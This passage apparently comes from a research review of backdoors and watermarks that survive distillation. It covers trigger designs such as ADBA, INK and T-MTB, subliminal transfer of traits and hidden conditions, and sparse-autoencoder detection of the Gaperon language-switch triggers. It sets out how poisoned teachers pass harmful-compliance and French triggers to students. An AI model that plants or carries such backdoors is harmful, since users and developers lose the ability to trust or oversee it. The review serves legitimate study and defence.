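The copies' watermark rates, measured as the excess over a network without the watermark, average 38.39% for entangled marks and 5.77% for ordinary ones. EWE lowered the original network's accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average, and by 3.3 points for the ResNet on Fashion-MNIST.

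ResNets are deep networks that add each block's input back to its output, and Jia and colleagues think these shortcuts make it harder to mix marked images with real members of the target class. On CIFAR-10, the copy's rate is low mostly because the original barely learned the mark. On CIFAR-100, the original had learned the mark, and the copy lost about two-thirds of it. Even at the CIFAR-10 rate, an owner could claim the copy with 95% confidence after just under 100 queries. That rate would be much less useful to an attacker who needs the trigger to work on a particular occasion.

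Two further experiments support the shared-neuron explanation. When Jia and colleagues pruned the neurons in the copy that fire least on ordinary inputs, the mark's success fell below 20% only after accuracy had dropped by more than 40 points. When they extracted a model while minimizing the soft nearest neighbor loss, using the right pair of classes, the mark's success on Fashion-MNIST fell from 48.81% to 6.34%.

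Their claim that nobody could remove an entangled mark without harming the stolen model no longer looks right. Xiao and colleagues designed a removal method specifically for entangled marks that cut EWE's success on CIFAR-10 by 91 points, while accuracy fell by about half a point.

Later tests of EWE gave very different results. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues found that more than 99% of marks survived extraction. *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15.00% when the copier received probabilities and 0.60% when it received only labels. The two teams probably used different kinds of marks, since networks without a watermark gave the owner's answer to 17.53% of Xiao and colleagues' marked images and to none of Mei and colleagues'. Whether EWE's marks survive seems to depend heavily on how the owner sets it up.

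Xiao and colleagues also tested whether more overlap means more inheritance. Their own watermark trains the network to treat images from many classes, all unrelated to the task, as one class. Without extra training for overlap, the overlap was 0.19 on their similarity scale of 0 to 1, and the copy gave the owner's answer on 57.33% of the watermark images. Training for overlap raised these figures to 0.92 and 92.00%. But when the network was trained only to keep the watermark images tightly clustered, the overlap was 0.04 and the copy still gave the owner's answer on 68.67% of them. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a trigger *needs* shared features to survive, unless the measure misses some of the sharing.

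The full method also works on audio. On Speech Commands, copies gave the watermark response to 94% to 95% of watermark recordings, compared with 9% for a network without the watermark. This count is lenient because it also accepts a second label that the watermark examples tend to cluster on.

### Rehearsing distillation

*Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced ADBA, in which an attacker publishes a teacher model and hopes that other people will distill it. Before publishing, the attacker distills the teacher into a "shadow" student, checks whether the trigger works on it, and adjusts both the teacher and the trigger until it does. The attacker therefore doesn't have to decide which features the trigger and the task should share.

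Across students with several architectures, ADBA succeeded on average 95.92% of the time on MNIST, 94.79% on CIFAR-10 and 90.19% on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. When Ge and colleagues varied the distillation settings, the averages were 91.72% on MNIST and 92.37% on CIFAR-10. Wang and Zhao object that triggers optimized this way may really be adversarial perturbations.

Mei and colleagues use rehearsal for watermarks, but they hold the trigger fixed during rehearsal and adjust only the teacher. Write $\theta_T$ for the teacher's weights and $\theta_S$ for those of a simulated student. The simulated student takes a distillation step on ordinary images,

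$$\theta_S'=\theta_S-\lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}}(\theta_T,\theta_S),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}}$ is the distillation loss and $\lambda$ the step size. The student's new weights depend on the teacher's, because the teacher supplied the answers. If $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WM}}$ is the simulated student's loss on triggered images, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WM}}}{\partial\theta_T}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WM}}}{\partial\theta_S'}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta_S'}{\partial\theta_T}.$$

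The last factor measures how a small change in the teacher would change what the student learns from ordinary images. Training the teacher with this gradient, plus a term that protects accuracy, shapes its answers to ordinary images so that the student also learns the trigger by imitating them.

This is consistent with the argument from identical teachers, because rehearsal changes the teacher's outputs on ordinary images.

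On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 99.87% of triggered images in students that received probabilities and 97.56% in students that received only labels. The label-only result is surprising because labels omit the teacher's small probabilities, so the information about the trigger is presumably in the labels of borderline images. On CIFAR-100, the label-only rate was 68.68%.

Networks without the watermark gave the target answer on only 0.32% of triggered images for CIFAR-10 and 0.12% for CIFAR-100, so the triggers don't produce that answer in just any network. Rehearsal matters more than the choice of trigger. Without it, copies lost most of the watermark with all three kinds of trigger that Mei and colleagues tried.

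### Triggers that ordinary images already contain

*INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) uses the variance of an image's grayscale pixel values, a rough measure of contrast, as its trigger. The distillation data will contain this trigger without the attacker's help. In INK-I, the attacker relabels the training images with the highest variance, usually 1% of the training set, as the target class, so the teacher learns to associate very high contrast with that class. The attacker can later activate the backdoor by raising an image's contrast. In INK-L, the attacker leaves the labels correct but alters some training images so that the network learns to rely on high variance as a sign of the target class.

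Any large collection of photographs includes some with high contrast. When someone distills the teacher on an untampered collection, the teacher gives those images the target label, and the student learns the rule from them. Once the teacher has labeled the images, the data contain both the complete trigger and examples of the target behavior, so they aren't clean data as defined earlier. INK therefore doesn't show that a student can learn a trigger it never sees.

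Liu and colleagues tested four distillation scenarios.

| Model | INK-I, CIFAR-10 | INK-L, CIFAR-10 | INK-I, GTSRB | INK-L, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 99.7% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| Student: same architecture and data | 99.5% | 94.3% | 85.3% | 96.0% |
| Student: different architecture | 99.8% | 95.1% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| Student: different dataset | 99.1% | 98.8% | – | – |
| Student: similar but different task | 99.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

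In the same scenarios, four conventional attacks succeeded between 0.1% and 3.5% of the time. The different dataset, CINIC-10, includes images from CIFAR-10, so the change is milder than it sounds. Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that variance has a similar distribution in different datasets, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments because it treats pixels as independent random draws, which is not true of photographs.

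Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, apply the same principle to ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection of photographs. They search ordinary images for a pattern that many of them nearly share, rather than choosing a property in advance, and relabel the images that have it. One version uses a small patch in the corner, and the other uses the coarse structure of the whole image (its low spatial frequencies). These triggers worked 94.83% to 98.96% of the time in ResNet students, while four conventional triggers worked less than 1% of the time. Accuracy dropped more than it did for most of Jia and colleagues' networks. A ResNet-50 teacher's accuracy fell from 76.74% to 73.12% with the corner patch and to 74.62% with the low-frequency pattern.

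Lee and colleagues attribute the inheritance partly to features that the triggers share with the main task. They ranked the network channels associated with each trigger by how active those channels are on ordinary images, and the channels for their own triggers generally ranked higher than those for conventional ones. The gap was small for the teacher's top four channels, where the low-frequency trigger scored 28.3 on this percentile scale and a conventional blended trigger scored 21.2, but it was larger for the top eight (51.8 against 21.8). Students kept the low-frequency trigger more than 96% of the time and the blended one about 0.1% of the time. The presence of the trigger in the distillation data explains that difference much better than shared features do.

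### Marks without a trigger

An owner can trace copies of a model without a trigger. In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) write a secret 64-bit string into the statistics of a teacher's outputs on ordinary images. They encode it twice, once in the average logits for each class and once in the intermediate features. The owner then reads the bits back from a suspect model.

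In ten runs on CIFAR-100, every student inherited the mark in the output it imitated, whether that was the logits or the features. The mark in the other output stayed at chance level, even though all the students started from their teacher's initial weights. So a mark can be part of how the teacher represents ordinary images and still disappear if the student imitates a different output.

The marks lowered the teacher's accuracy by 1.3 points, and Karim and colleagues detected them in 39 of 40 students with other architectures. An older distillation watermark, CosWM, showed up in nine of the ten teachers but in none of their students. *PDF* (2026) also relies on the logits, adding a pattern specific to one device so that an owner can trace a distilled copy to the device that leaked the model.

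### What each method assumes about the distillation data

EWE seems to require the fewest assumptions, since the student needs only ordinary inputs from the task. But Jia and colleagues tested it with a copier who had the original model's architecture and training images, which are about the most favorable conditions for extraction.

Rehearsal also depends on real distillation resembling the practice run, though the resemblance can be quite loose. Mei and colleagues rehearsed on the teacher's own training images, yet their mark survived at rates above 94% when the copier used other image collections as queries. The rates were lower in smaller students that also trained on the correct labels, at 73.87% on CIFAR-10 and 80.67% on CIFAR-100. Training on correct labels probably weakens what students learn about the trigger from the teacher's answers, although these students also had a different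 architecture.

INK and Lee and colleagues' method both need the natural pattern to occur in the student's data and the teacher to label the images that have it, but the data can be poor for the task itself. When Lee and colleagues distilled on computer-generated images, the students reached only about 15% accuracy, yet the trigger worked at least 94% of the time. When they used a 50-class subset of ImageNet without the target class, the trigger's success rate fell to zero. This result is less informative than it looks, because a student that sees no examples of a class is unlikely to predict that class.

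Even a conventional watermark can survive copying, depending on which queries the copier chooses. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports that conventional backdoor marks failed in every configuration when the copier queried only with ordinary inputs, in both neural networks and hyperdimensional computing classifiers. Mei and colleagues found a similar result on CIFAR-10, where a conventional mark survived 1.20% of the time when the copier queried with real photographs. When the copier instead used 20 million synthetic queries, the same kind of mark survived 84.80% of the time. Synthetic images can differ greatly from photographs, so some of them probably reveal how the teacher behaves near the trigger.

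Fingerprints for language models, which identify a copy by its characteristic answers, can be just as sensitive to the data. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), students trained on 1,000 of a teacher's written replies. The student showed the teacher's math fingerprint on 0 of 100 test questions when the prompts included no math problems, on 57 when they included 50, and on 93 when they included 800. By contrast, *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports a fingerprint that a student picked up from clean teacher outputs alone. The student matched it 88% of the time, up from 31% before training, while three competing fingerprints matched at most 50% of the time.

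## The case that language-model students can inherit triggers

A language model gives a student much more to imitate than an image classifier does. At every position, it assigns a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens, including many it will almost never write. People who expect language-model students to inherit triggers think a backdoor affects these probabilities in one of two ways. Ordinary text may contain pieces of the trigger, and each piece may slightly change the teacher's probabilities. Or, if teacher and student started as the same network, planting the backdoor may have shifted the teacher's outputs even on unrelated prompts, and a student that imitates those outputs may move toward the backdoor too.

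Early attacks on text models rehearsed distillation, as the image attacks did. In *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a shadow model to search for triggers that survive distillation. The real student then acquires the backdoor while training only on clean data. De Muri and colleagues point out that this attack targeted text classification and assumed that the attacker knew the distillation data.

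### A trigger made of common words

T-MTB, the method of De Muri and colleagues, doesn't require the attacker to simulate distillation beforehand. Its trigger combines several words that are each common in the kind of data people distill on but rarely occur together, so the teacher looks normal. Each word on its own still nudges the teacher's probabilities toward the target behavior.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a teacher's logit for switching to French is $-15$ on an ordinary prompt, and each of three trigger words adds 6.5:

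$$\Pr(\text{French}) = \sigma(-15 + 6.5\,m),$$

where $m$ is the number of trigger words in the prompt. With no trigger words the probability is about 0.0000003. With one it is 0.0002, with two it is 0.12, and with all three it is 0.99. A student that trains on a few thousand written replies to one-word prompts will probably never see any French. A student that matches logits sees the probability rise several hundredfold whenever one of the words appears. Each such prompt adds only about 0.001 to the divergence, but there are thousands of them and they all push the same way. If the student learns that each word adds 6.5 and simply sums the effects, it will switch to French on the full trigger without ever having seen it.

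Effects may not add up so neatly in real networks, but De Muri and colleagues found that the trigger works better in the student when more of the distillation prompts contain at least one of the trigger's words.

They tested two target behaviors, answering harmful requests and replying in French. In each case below, they chose the trigger words with Alpaca in mind and distilled on Alpaca by matching logits. Each cell gives the FTR followed by the ASR, in percent.

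| Teacher and student | Harmful answers, teacher | Harmful answers, student | French, teacher | French, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1 / 99.0 | 1.9 / 23.9 | 4.4 / 92.1 | 1.9 / 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 4.3 / 98.4 | 45.3 / 63.3 | 2.8 / 82.9 | 1.7 / 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 3.1 / 96.3 | 5.1 / 25.3 | 4.1 / 89.8 | 1.9 / 62.8 |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 4.0 / 98.1 | 21.1 / 20.7 | 4.1 / 89.8 | 3.3 / 68.6 |

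The French results are the clearest evidence that a language-model student can inherit a trigger. The students hardly ever use French without the trigger, and students of a clean teacher never do. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 students have identical French figures, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. If so, it is probably the Llama 2 figure, because other runs with the Llama 3 student gave about 64%.

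### Inherited triggers and weakened refusals

On harmful requests, the Qwen student has by far the highest ASR, but mostly because it lost its general tendency to refuse. The trigger adds only 18 percentage points. In the two Llama pairs it adds 20 to 22 points, even though their ASRs are less than half as high. By this measure, the Qwen student did not inherit the backdoor any better than the Llama students did. The Mistral student answers about 21% of harmful requests with or without the trigger, so it shows only a loss of refusals.

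It is less clear what weakened Qwen's refusals. The poisoned teacher may be responsible, or training on ordinary instructions may have been enough. The clean-teacher control, in which students answered about 10% of harmful requests, used the Llama 3 pair, so it doesn't show which explanation is right for Qwen. Distillation between the two Qwen models doesn't turn every conditional rule into a general habit, so that can't be the explanation. The French student, trained with the same pair, responded to its trigger 49.7% of the time and had a false-alarm rate of only 1.7%.

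Training settings can also produce a misleadingly high ASR. With a high learning rate, the Llama 3 student reached an ASR of 78.9% on harmful requests, but its FTR rose to 18.0% and its MMLU score fell to 38%, from about 60% at gentler settings. The ASR was still about 61 points higher than the FTR, so the student had inherited a strong response to the trigger despite losing general ability.

A trigger can transfer even if the attacker guesses the distillation data wrongly. De Muri and colleagues chose trigger words for Alpaca but distilled on other datasets. The French trigger worked 50.2% of the time after distillation on programming tasks, 13.4% on ShareGPT (a collection of real chatbot conversations), and 10.6% on mathematics. They attribute this transfer to the datasets' shared English vocabulary.

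For harmful answers, the ASR was 7.8% on ShareGPT and 8.9% on programming, compared with FTRs of about 2%. The trigger therefore still had an effect, but an attacker would have gained nothing over an ordinary distilled model, because students of a *clean* teacher answered 9% of harmful requests in both cases without a trigger. The backdoored teacher had practiced refusing untriggered harmful requests, which probably made its students more cautious than usual.

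Choosing words from several datasets sometimes helped. When the pool included words from Alpaca, ShareGPT and the programming data, the attack success rate for harmful answers after distillation on ShareGPT rose to 59.9%. But when the attacker also drew on the mathematics data, the French trigger worked only 0.8% of the time after distillation on mathematics. An attacker can therefore succeed without knowing exactly which dataset will be used, though including that dataset in the pool doesn't guarantee success.

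Smaller students seem to inherit less. Mansurov and colleagues built a trigger of the same kind for refusals and trained students to match the teacher's logits on the same questions. The student as large as its Qwen teacher refused 69.0% of triggered prompts, while the smaller Qwen student refused 19.0%. In the Gemma family, the rates were 85.5% and 56.5%. The smaller students also start from different weights, so size may not be the only cause.

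### Subliminal learning

T-MTB works only if the data contains pieces of the trigger. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that wasn't a number. A student trained on these sequences became more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal.

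Part of the explanation is a theorem about two networks that start from the same weights $\theta_0$. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work through the one-step case in detail, and the main argument is short. The teacher takes one small gradient step to reduce some loss $\mathcal{L}$, for example its error on a task:

$$\Delta_T = -\epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_0).$$

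The student then imitates some output $f$ of the teacher on an input $x$, which may have nothing to do with that task. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $f(x)$ with respect to the weights, taken at $\theta_0$. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by approximately $J\Delta_T$. One gradient step on half the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, moves the student's weights by

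$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T.$$

The effect of this step on the teacher's original loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_S \approx -\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \le 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so, to first order, imitating the teacher on any input either lowers the student's loss on the teacher's task or leaves it unchanged.

The argument assumes that both networks start from the same weights, that the teacher has taken only one gradient step, and that both steps are small enough for the linear approximation to hold. The teacher's output on $x$ must also have changed, because otherwise $J\Delta_T$ is zero and the student learns nothing, which agrees with the argument from identical teachers.

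A backdoored teacher trains on both clean and triggered examples, so $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of two parts. The theorem guarantees only that the student's step doesn't increase this sum, without guaranteeing a minimum improvement or any progress on the triggered part.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits. It has ten outputs, one per digit, and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits with the ten outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights and learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), this student still classified more than 50% of the test digits correctly, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

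Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds to test whether the one-step argument describes real training, which takes hundreds of steps. Accuracy averaged 55.28% and ranged from 26.31% to 76.04%. The imitation gradient pointed slightly toward better digit reading on 78% of steps. Its cosine with the digit-reading gradient averaged only 0.0075, so the two were almost at right angles, and the student learned from a very slight bias that persisted throughout training.

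They then removed that bias by subtracting any part of the imitation gradient that pointed toward better digit reading. Accuracy fell to 10.14%, so this student could not read digits, but it matched the teacher's extra outputs on the distillation data as well as the first student did.

Li and colleagues found that the student in this experiment had to start with the same weights as the teacher, and that random noise worked better than real images. They argue that noise reveals more of what changed inside the teacher because it excites many directions in the network at once. The number of extra outputs also matters, because three outputs can reveal only a few of those directions.

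### What happens when the base models differ

The theorem doesn't apply when teacher and student start from different weights, and in several tests the effect disappeared. The original owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and distilled it through its answers to unrelated questions. A student from the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at letter counting. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% when its teacher had not been trained to count. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly, so it was able to learn the task.

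Later work has shown that shared weights greatly help transfer but are not necessary for it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used number sequences to pass animal preferences between small Pythia language models that differed in initial weights, training data order, or both, and compared each student with controls. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students named the target animal with higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When initial weights and data order both differed, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

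Cross-model transfer was much more common when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities include a raised probability for the word "bear", even in text with no animals. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, almost none of the preference passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Much of this transfer is therefore ordinary imitation of a visible preference. T-MTB's French trigger probably passed from Llama 2 to Mistral in the same way, because French words mean the same thing in both models.

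Replications in which teacher and student share a base model have also given mixed results. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced the effect strongly in Qwen, more weakly in Gemma and hardly at all in Ministral. Even in Qwen, students became *less* likely to name three of the animals their teachers favored.

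In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a network's weights and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues got transfer while training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so "artifact" seems too strong. But Nief and colleagues are right that the effect is fragile. One of their student models mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% without it.

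### A hidden condition learned from numbers

Unlike a general preference such as a love of owls, a backdoor takes effect only under a certain condition. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether subliminal learning can pass on that condition too. They trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. They then trained students from the same base model to match the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 number sequences it had generated. They restricted those probabilities to the 29 tokens that can appear in a number sequence, so the students' training data contained no names, no French, and no probabilities for French words.

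The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the prompts with male names or no names. The teachers' rate was 95.5%. The trigger also worked for female names the teacher had never trained on (20.2%). This is the best evidence that a language-model student can inherit a trigger without being exposed to it.

The transfer was modest and uneven, with rates of 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% in the three students. It also depended on training only the attention layers, which the researchers acknowledge is not standard practice. When they applied LoRA of the same rank to all the attention and MLP layers, the rate never exceeded 1.0%.

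Students could learn from sampled numbers instead of probabilities, but they needed far more data. One student, trained on 4.5 million sequences, first answered in French after about 3.4 million. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly reports that misaligned behavior passes to students more weakly through sampled text than through the teacher's full distribution.

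A female name is also an unusual trigger. The base model had a representation of female names before the trigger was planted, so the student only had to learn a link between two things it already represented. The experiment doesn't show that a made-up code word, which has no such existing concept, would transfer equally well.

### Why models in the same family still lose standard triggers

These results make it harder to explain why the six standard backdoors that De Muri and colleagues tested almost disappeared in distillation between Llama 2 models of the same size, even though the students were trained to match their teachers' logits. If a student can learn a condition from numbers, we would expect it to learn one from ordinary instructions too.

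De Muri and colleagues attribute their result to the trigger words being missing from the data. Their experiments on word frequency support this, but it can't be the whole explanation. One of their six backdoors used the made-up word "BadMagic", and the student complied with only 0.7% of triggered requests. Mansurov and colleagues planted the same word as a trigger for refusals, then trained a Gemma student of the same size as the teacher to match the teacher's logits on everyday questions. The student refused 41.5% of triggered prompts, 37.5 points more than without the trigger. Two arbitrary five-digit numbers worked about as well as triggers. In the Qwen student of the same size as its teacher, these three triggers raised the refusal rate by only 8 to 13.5 points.

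The strength of the teacher's backdoor may account for some of the difference. The BadMagic teacher in De Muri and colleagues' test complied 23.3% of the time, while Mansurov and colleagues' teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts. Strength alone isn't enough, since the teacher with the code word complied 93.3% of the time and its student still lost the backdoor. But that teacher had gone through its own training on human feedback, and its weaker MMLU score suggests that its weights had moved far from the student's starting point, where the one-step theorem gives little guidance. Tang and colleagues varied the starting weights for animal preferences, but the six standard backdoors had no comparable control.

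The target behavior may matter even more. All six standard backdoors push a model toward compliance, which barely changes its output on Alpaca's harmless instructions because it complies with those anyway. A slight push toward refusal or French raises the probability of words that don't belong in the reply, and a student that matches logits can learn from that. T-MTB's main results fit this explanation. In the four pairs of models distilled on Alpaca with the usual training settings, the trigger added 48 to 65 points for French and at most 22 for harmful answers. De Muri and colleagues had regarded French as the harder test because French tokens are rare in the distillation data. Harmful compliance can also transfer strongly. The trigger added about 61 points at the high learning rate, and 53.5 points on ShareGPT when the attacker chose words from three datasets.

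The explanation based on target behavior also relies on comparing experiments that differ in other ways. De Muri and colleagues chose the best-performing trigger words separately for each behavior, and Mansurov and colleagues used different models and data. To test the explanation directly, researchers could plant the same rare word in two copies of one model, making it trigger French in one copy and harmful compliance in the other, and then distill both on the same harmless instructions.

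## The case that sparse features isolate the trigger

A distilled student learns about a trigger only from its teacher's outputs, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on a network's internal activations, which should provide more direct evidence. If a secret phrase makes a model switch to French, the model's activations on that phrase must differ from its activations on other text. Proponents of sparse features expect an SAE to give this difference its own feature, because the difference is rare and looks much the same whenever it occurs.

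The SAE's training loss shows when this should happen. Suppose the trigger adds a vector of length $c$ to the activation, in a direction that no other feature covers, and a share $r$ of the training tokens carry it. If the SAE ignores the trigger, its squared error on each of those tokens rises by $c^2$. With a dedicated feature of strength $a$, the extra error is only $(c-a)^2$, but the sparsity penalty adds $\lambda a$. The best choice is $a=c-\lambda/2$, and the average saving per token is then

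$$r\left(c-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

As long as $c$ is larger than $\lambda/2$, a dedicated feature lowers the training loss, however rare the trigger is. But a dictionary has a fixed number of features, so a feature for one token in a million takes a place that could go to one that is useful far more often. SAEs should therefore isolate triggers much more reliably when more of their training data contains them. This argument doesn't imply that removing the feature would stop the behavior.

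### The Gaperon backdoors and their circuit

The most detailed tests use the Gaperon models. Their French trigger is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and their German one is "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". *Gaperon* reports that the developers scattered 25,600 poisoned passages per trigger through 2 to 4 trillion tokens of training text, so each model saw each passage once. Even the smallest model learned to switch languages about 90% of the time after a trigger.

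Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the model with 8 billion parameters (8B). Their main tool was activation patching. They ran the model on a triggered prompt and stored its activations, then ran it again with the trigger destroyed, so that it preferred English. Next they put a single stored activation back into the second run and measured how much of the preference for French returned:

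$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupt}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where $D$ is the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. A component with high recovery carries information that the switch depends on.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the pieces of the phrase and move the result to its last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The heads seem to assemble each word and then add the words together, since word order hardly matters. Five of the six orders work at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal works about 70% of the time. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the pieces within and across words, the model still favored French on only 12% of prompts.

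The signal then travels through the middle layers at that one position, and destroying the activation there, at any layer, stops the switch almost completely. In many of these layers, simple classifiers trained to tell French from English label the triggered activations as English. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal is perpendicular to the direction that normally separates the two languages. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the signal depends on one position, because that direction is unstable in the layers where the signal is hardest to detect. Finally, the MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words, which accounts for about 62% of the effect.

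The trigger also reuses parts of the network that handle ordinary French and German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* ranks attention heads by their importance for the trigger and, separately, for the language of normal text. In all three model sizes, the two top-ten lists share three to six heads, when chance would produce almost no overlap. A sparse feature might therefore isolate the trigger in the middle layers but not at the end of the network, where triggered French and ordinary French pass through the same components.

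### Searching the dictionary for the trigger

Antoun and colleagues used this map of the circuit to decide where to look for features. They trained SAEs on 1B and 8B Gaperon models, using 4 billion tokens for each SAE. Some SAEs reconstructed the output of a layer's attention heads, others the output of its MLP, and others the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its outputs.

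They then compared each feature's activity on three sets of text: 5,000 English prompts that ended with the trigger, 10,000 requests to translate English into French or German, and 100,000 documents from the pretraining mix without the trigger. In the first set, they recorded features at the trigger's last token, where the circuit gathers the signal. The translation requests help exclude features that respond to the target language or to an instruction to use it.

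To score each feature, they combined precision $P$, the share of its activations that occur on triggers, with recall $R$, the share of triggers on which it fires:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 is a demanding score here because ordinary text vastly outnumbers triggers. The top feature in one 8B SAE has an F1 of 0.9989, which corresponds to about eleven mistakes in total across 5,000 triggers and roughly 100 million ordinary tokens. Even a feature with an F1 of 0.32 may fire on only one ordinary token in 5,000.

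However, the comparison has no near-misses, such as the scrambled phrases Kulumba and colleagues used. A feature that fires on the trigger's last word, whatever precedes it, could get a perfect score if that word never appears in the other two sets. A high F1 therefore shows that a feature separates triggered prompts from normal text, but not that it recognizes the whole phrase.

Antoun and colleagues also tested whether intervening on any of these detectors changed the model's output language. In the ablation test, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, zeroed up to ten of the best-scoring features, and measured how far the rate of French or German fell on 100 triggered prompts. They counted the result only if the model still produced the target language at least half the time with the reconstruction alone. In the steering test, they added one feature's direction to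 the activations on 100 prompts without the trigger and checked whether the model switched language.

### Perfect detectors that control nothing

The clearest results come from layer 15 of the 8B model, with SAEs trained on data that included extra triggered examples. Each cell gives the best result among four SAEs, so the numbers in a row may come from different SAEs.

| Site | French: F1 | French: steering rate | French: drop after ablation | German: F1 | German: steering rate | German: drop after ablation |
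|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points | 1.000 | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP output | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points | 1.000 | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points | 1.000 | 0% | 92 points |

All three sites contain perfect detectors for both triggers, but only the residual stream gives useful control. For example, one attention SAE has a feature with an F1 of 1.0 for French. Steering with that SAE's features produced French on at most 1% of clean prompts, and after ablation the model still wrote French on every triggered prompt.

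The structure of the network makes this less surprising. If $x$ is the residual stream entering a layer, the stream leaving it is

$$x' = x + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

Heads in layers 3 to 7 put the trigger signal in $x$, so it is already there by layer 15. The attention heads in layer 15 can respond to the signal, and an SAE can pick out that response perfectly. But deleting the response leaves the signal in $x$, so the model still switches to French.

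In the residual stream, an SAE with 32,768 features gave the best French result. On triggered prompts, the model wrote French 82% of the time with the reconstruction in place and 3% of the time after ablation. With the same SAE, German fell from 92% to zero. Any serious damage at the one position everything passes through would also stop the switch, but that probably isn't what happened, because after ablation the model returned to English on 89% of French-triggered and 97% of German-triggered prompts. These tests didn't measure whether the model could still write French or German when asked.

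Two of the four residual SAEs failed the reconstruction check before any ablation, even though both contained perfect detectors. With their reconstructions in place, the model never wrote French on triggered prompts and wrote German on at most a third of them. So an SAE can have a feature that detects the trigger perfectly and still lose the trigger's effect.

In ordinary models, too, features that detect something are often poor at controlling the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make particular words more likely. They find that few features do both well. When they strongly amplified a feature that fires on the word "primary", the model kept repeating "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. Choosing output features instead made steering two to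 three times as effective. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, similarly found that replacing half of the top-ranked features with random lower-ranked ones sometimes improved steering.

Arad and colleagues found output features mostly in late layers, but using later layers didn't help with the Gaperon trigger. At layer 31, the last layer of the 8B model, the top French feature promotes common French words. A standard gradient-based estimate also ranks it among the most influential features on 92% of the prompts tested. Yet steering with features from this layer produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating them left the French rate slightly higher, at 77% instead of 71%. Antoun and colleagues think these features reflect a language choice the model has already made.

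### Stopping the switch and causing it

Suppressing the behavior should be easier than inducing it, because it takes only one broken link, whereas inducing the behavior means supplying everything the later layers need. The German results fit this expectation. In a separate set of residual-stream SAEs covering nearly every layer, ablation reduced German by up to 68 points in the 1B model and was effective across much of the early and middle layers of the 8B model. Steering never produced German more than 1% of the time in either model. French was somewhat easier to induce, with a peak of 54% at layer 22 of the 8B model.

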